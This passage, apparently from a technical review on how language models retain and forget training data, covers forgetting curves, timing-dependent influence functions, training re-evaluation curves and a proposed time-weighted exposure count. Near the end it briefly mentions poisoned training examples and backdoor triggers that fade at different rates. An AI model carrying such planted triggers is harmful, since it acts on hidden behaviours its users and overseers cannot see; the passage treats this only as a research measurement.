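This does not show that the trace was gone. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 nats, so it would probably have detected an effect that persisted at full size, but it could easily have missed one that had shrunk by half. For the musician, the corresponding figure was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so the final result provides almost no evidence about forgetting. If these models retained 21% of the gain, as OLMo 2 did for its early documents, the difference for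 the invented person would be 0.008, close to the measured 0.0095. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly nine times as many seeds.

The parameters changed in the opposite way, moving further apart as training continued. The distance between a model with the replaced sequence and its unchanged counterpart was 1.4 after 50 updates, 220 halfway through training and 237 at the end, which is 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The distance was nearly the same whether the sequence contained a passage or random characters. Changing one sequence slightly alters the course of training, and the two models keep diverging long after the effect of the sequence's content has faded. Distance between parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much of an exposure the model retains.

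### Wrong answers without erasure

A model may also fail to give a fact that it still partly retains. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact after another with repeated statements, many of the earlier facts disappeared from its answers. But even when the model no longer used a fact correctly in any answer, a sentence stating that fact kept about 69% of its original gain in log-probability. In 69% of the failed answers they examined, the model gave the most recently learned fact instead. The newer fact seems to have displaced the older one in the answers without removing it from the parameters.

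Models can recover some forgotten facts without being retrained on them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that learn facts about 500 new individuals. Accuracy on the old facts collapses early in this training, then recovers while training on the new facts continues. With only 125 or 250 new individuals, accuracy falls less, and in one type of model the drop nearly disappears. A researcher who tested the model only at the lowest point would report severe forgetting, even though a later test might show hardly any. Cao and colleagues had seen something similar in pretrained models, which could lose a kind of fact after one round of training and recover it after a round on something unrelated.

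The gradual decline in Banaei and colleagues' study is a different phenomenon, since they measured loss over whole documents and saw no such recovery during pretraining. But for facts learned in fine-tuning, researchers should report a retention figure together with the test they used and when they gave it. The same caution applies to the frequent facts in LMEnt that a model learned and later got wrong, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had lost the fact.

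### Influence that depends on timing

Standard influence functions give two identical training examples the same score, even if the model saw one at the beginning of training and the other at the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead estimate the effect of removing an example from the particular update in which the model trained on it. For an example $z$ at update $s$ and a query $q$, the estimated rise in the final loss is

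$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at update $k$, $H_k$ the curvature of the loss on that batch, $I$ the identity matrix and $\theta_T$ the final parameters. The right-hand end of the formula, multiplied by $\eta_s$, is the change that the example made to the parameters. The product in the middle describes what the later updates did to that change.

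With a single parameter, constant learning rate $\eta$ and constant curvature $h$, each update leaves a fraction $1-\eta h$ of an earlier change to the parameter. If $\eta h$ is 0.001, 37% of the change is left after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. In a large model, changes disappear quickly in directions with high curvature and last in flat directions. The sum of many fast and slow decays can be nearly straight on a logarithmic time scale, which may be why the measured forgetting curves have that shape.

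Wang and colleagues applied the method to a model with 410 million parameters. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found that examples seen at the very start of training had a large influence on the final model, examples seen for a long time afterward had little, and influence then rose steadily toward the end. Choosing training batches carefully only during the early and late periods worked nearly as well as doing so throughout. The method assumes plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained the model with a different optimizer. They compared the method's estimates with real retraining only on a small image classifier, where the two agreed well.

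An example's influence fell most when similar examples followed it. The later examples make the earlier one redundant, just as duplicates lower each other's leave-one-out effects. This can happen without any forgetting, so a falling influence score does not by itself show that a model has forgotten something.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that influence can also change sign. They trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. Early on, while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the example of a dog helped it predict the properties of sparrows. Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made those predictions worse. They also retrained the network with certain examples removed only for short periods. Removing an example had the largest effect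 when its estimated influence was highest. In language models, they found similar sudden changes, around known stages of learning, in the influence between structural tokens such as brackets and other delimiters.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention more directly. They calculated a finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on and plotted the losses in the order of training. The curve dips where retention is best, and would be flat if the model retained all batches equally. They collected 600 such curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

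They could predict the shape of the curve before training. The main ingredient is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update and so gradually erases earlier changes. With weight decay $\lambda$, the contribution of update $i$ to the final parameters has the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{k=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_k\lambda)$$

and the predicted dip at that point is proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}\,(i/T)^m$. The second factor lowers the weight of early batches further, because the change that would help with a given batch drifts as the rest of the model develops. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a rule for the exponent $m$ on their smallest models, and the predicted curves for larger ones had correlations of about 0.98 with the real ones.

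Weight decay explains little of the forgetting in the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining. With that stage's settings, it would shrink even an early change to the weights by less than 10%, but the early documents lost 79% of their measured effect. Most of that loss must come from training on other text.

The dips could also be used to decide where to put good data. In one experiment, Bergsma and colleagues placed text with extra code in a different tenth of the training run each time. The final loss on code was lowest when this text fell where the curve dipped most, which was not always at the end. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the best place was before the drop. They use the same reasoning to explain why Llama 3's largest model did not benefit from practice problems added at the very end. That phase lasted about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero.

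Early data had a large influence in Wang and colleagues' study but leaves hardly any dip in these curves. Both results can hold because the studies measure different things. Early batches can shape the model's general ability, which affects its loss on all text, even if the model later forgets the batches themselves.

### A time-weighted count

These findings suggest replacing the repetition count with a sum in which each exposure has a weight for how much of it should survive:

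$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\eta_{t_i})\;R(S_i), \qquad S_i = \sum_{k>t_i}\eta_k$$

Here $t_i$ is the update at which exposure $i$ happened, $J$ is the immediate gain at that learning rate, and $R$ is the fraction of that gain that is retained. $S_i$ is the sum of the learning rates of all later updates, because an update with a tiny learning rate can't erase much. If $J$ and $R$ were constant, $W$ would be proportional to the ordinary repetition count. For OLMo 2, an exposure before update 4,000 has a weight of $0.0843\times0.21$, or 0.018 nats per token, and one after update 20,000 has almost the same weight. An ordinary count therefore worked well in that run, but only because of its schedule.

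The shape of $R$ determines how the corpus size enters. Suppose that the learning rate is constant and that the surviving fraction falls as $t^{-b}$ after $t$ more tokens, with $b$ between 0 and 1. Then $n$ exposures spread evenly over $D$ tokens leave a total proportional to

$$\frac{n}{D^{\,b}}$$

At $b=0$, nothing fades and only the number of appearances, $n$, matters. As $b$ approaches 1, the total approaches $n/D$, the number of appearances per training token. At $b=0.5$, a corpus five times as large needs 2.2 times as many copies for the same effect, so neither the count nor the count per token is the right unit. The survival figures from OLMo 2 correspond to a $b$ of roughly 0.5 over the first few thousand updates and 0.7 after that. These estimates are crude because the learning rate was also falling.

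A single training run can't determine both $J$ and $R$, since a document that appears late is learned at a low learning rate and also has less training after it. Separating them would take several runs that branch from the same checkpoint, with different learning rates before and after a randomly timed exposure. The number of copies and the intervals between them should vary independently. The model also needs testing within a few updates of each exposure, when it forgets fastest. Corpora such as LMEnt, which record the update at which each passage about a fact appeared, could then be used to test whether the weights also work for facts that nobody planted.

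The weights would probably differ between outcomes. A model needs a much lower loss to recite a passage than to show a detectable trace of it, and it can stop giving a fact in its answers while keeping most of the gain in log-probability. Souly and colleagues' triggers faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, so for those behaviors $R$ would have to depend on more than the later learning rates. A sum of positive weights also can't represent an example that helps at one stage of training and hurts at another.
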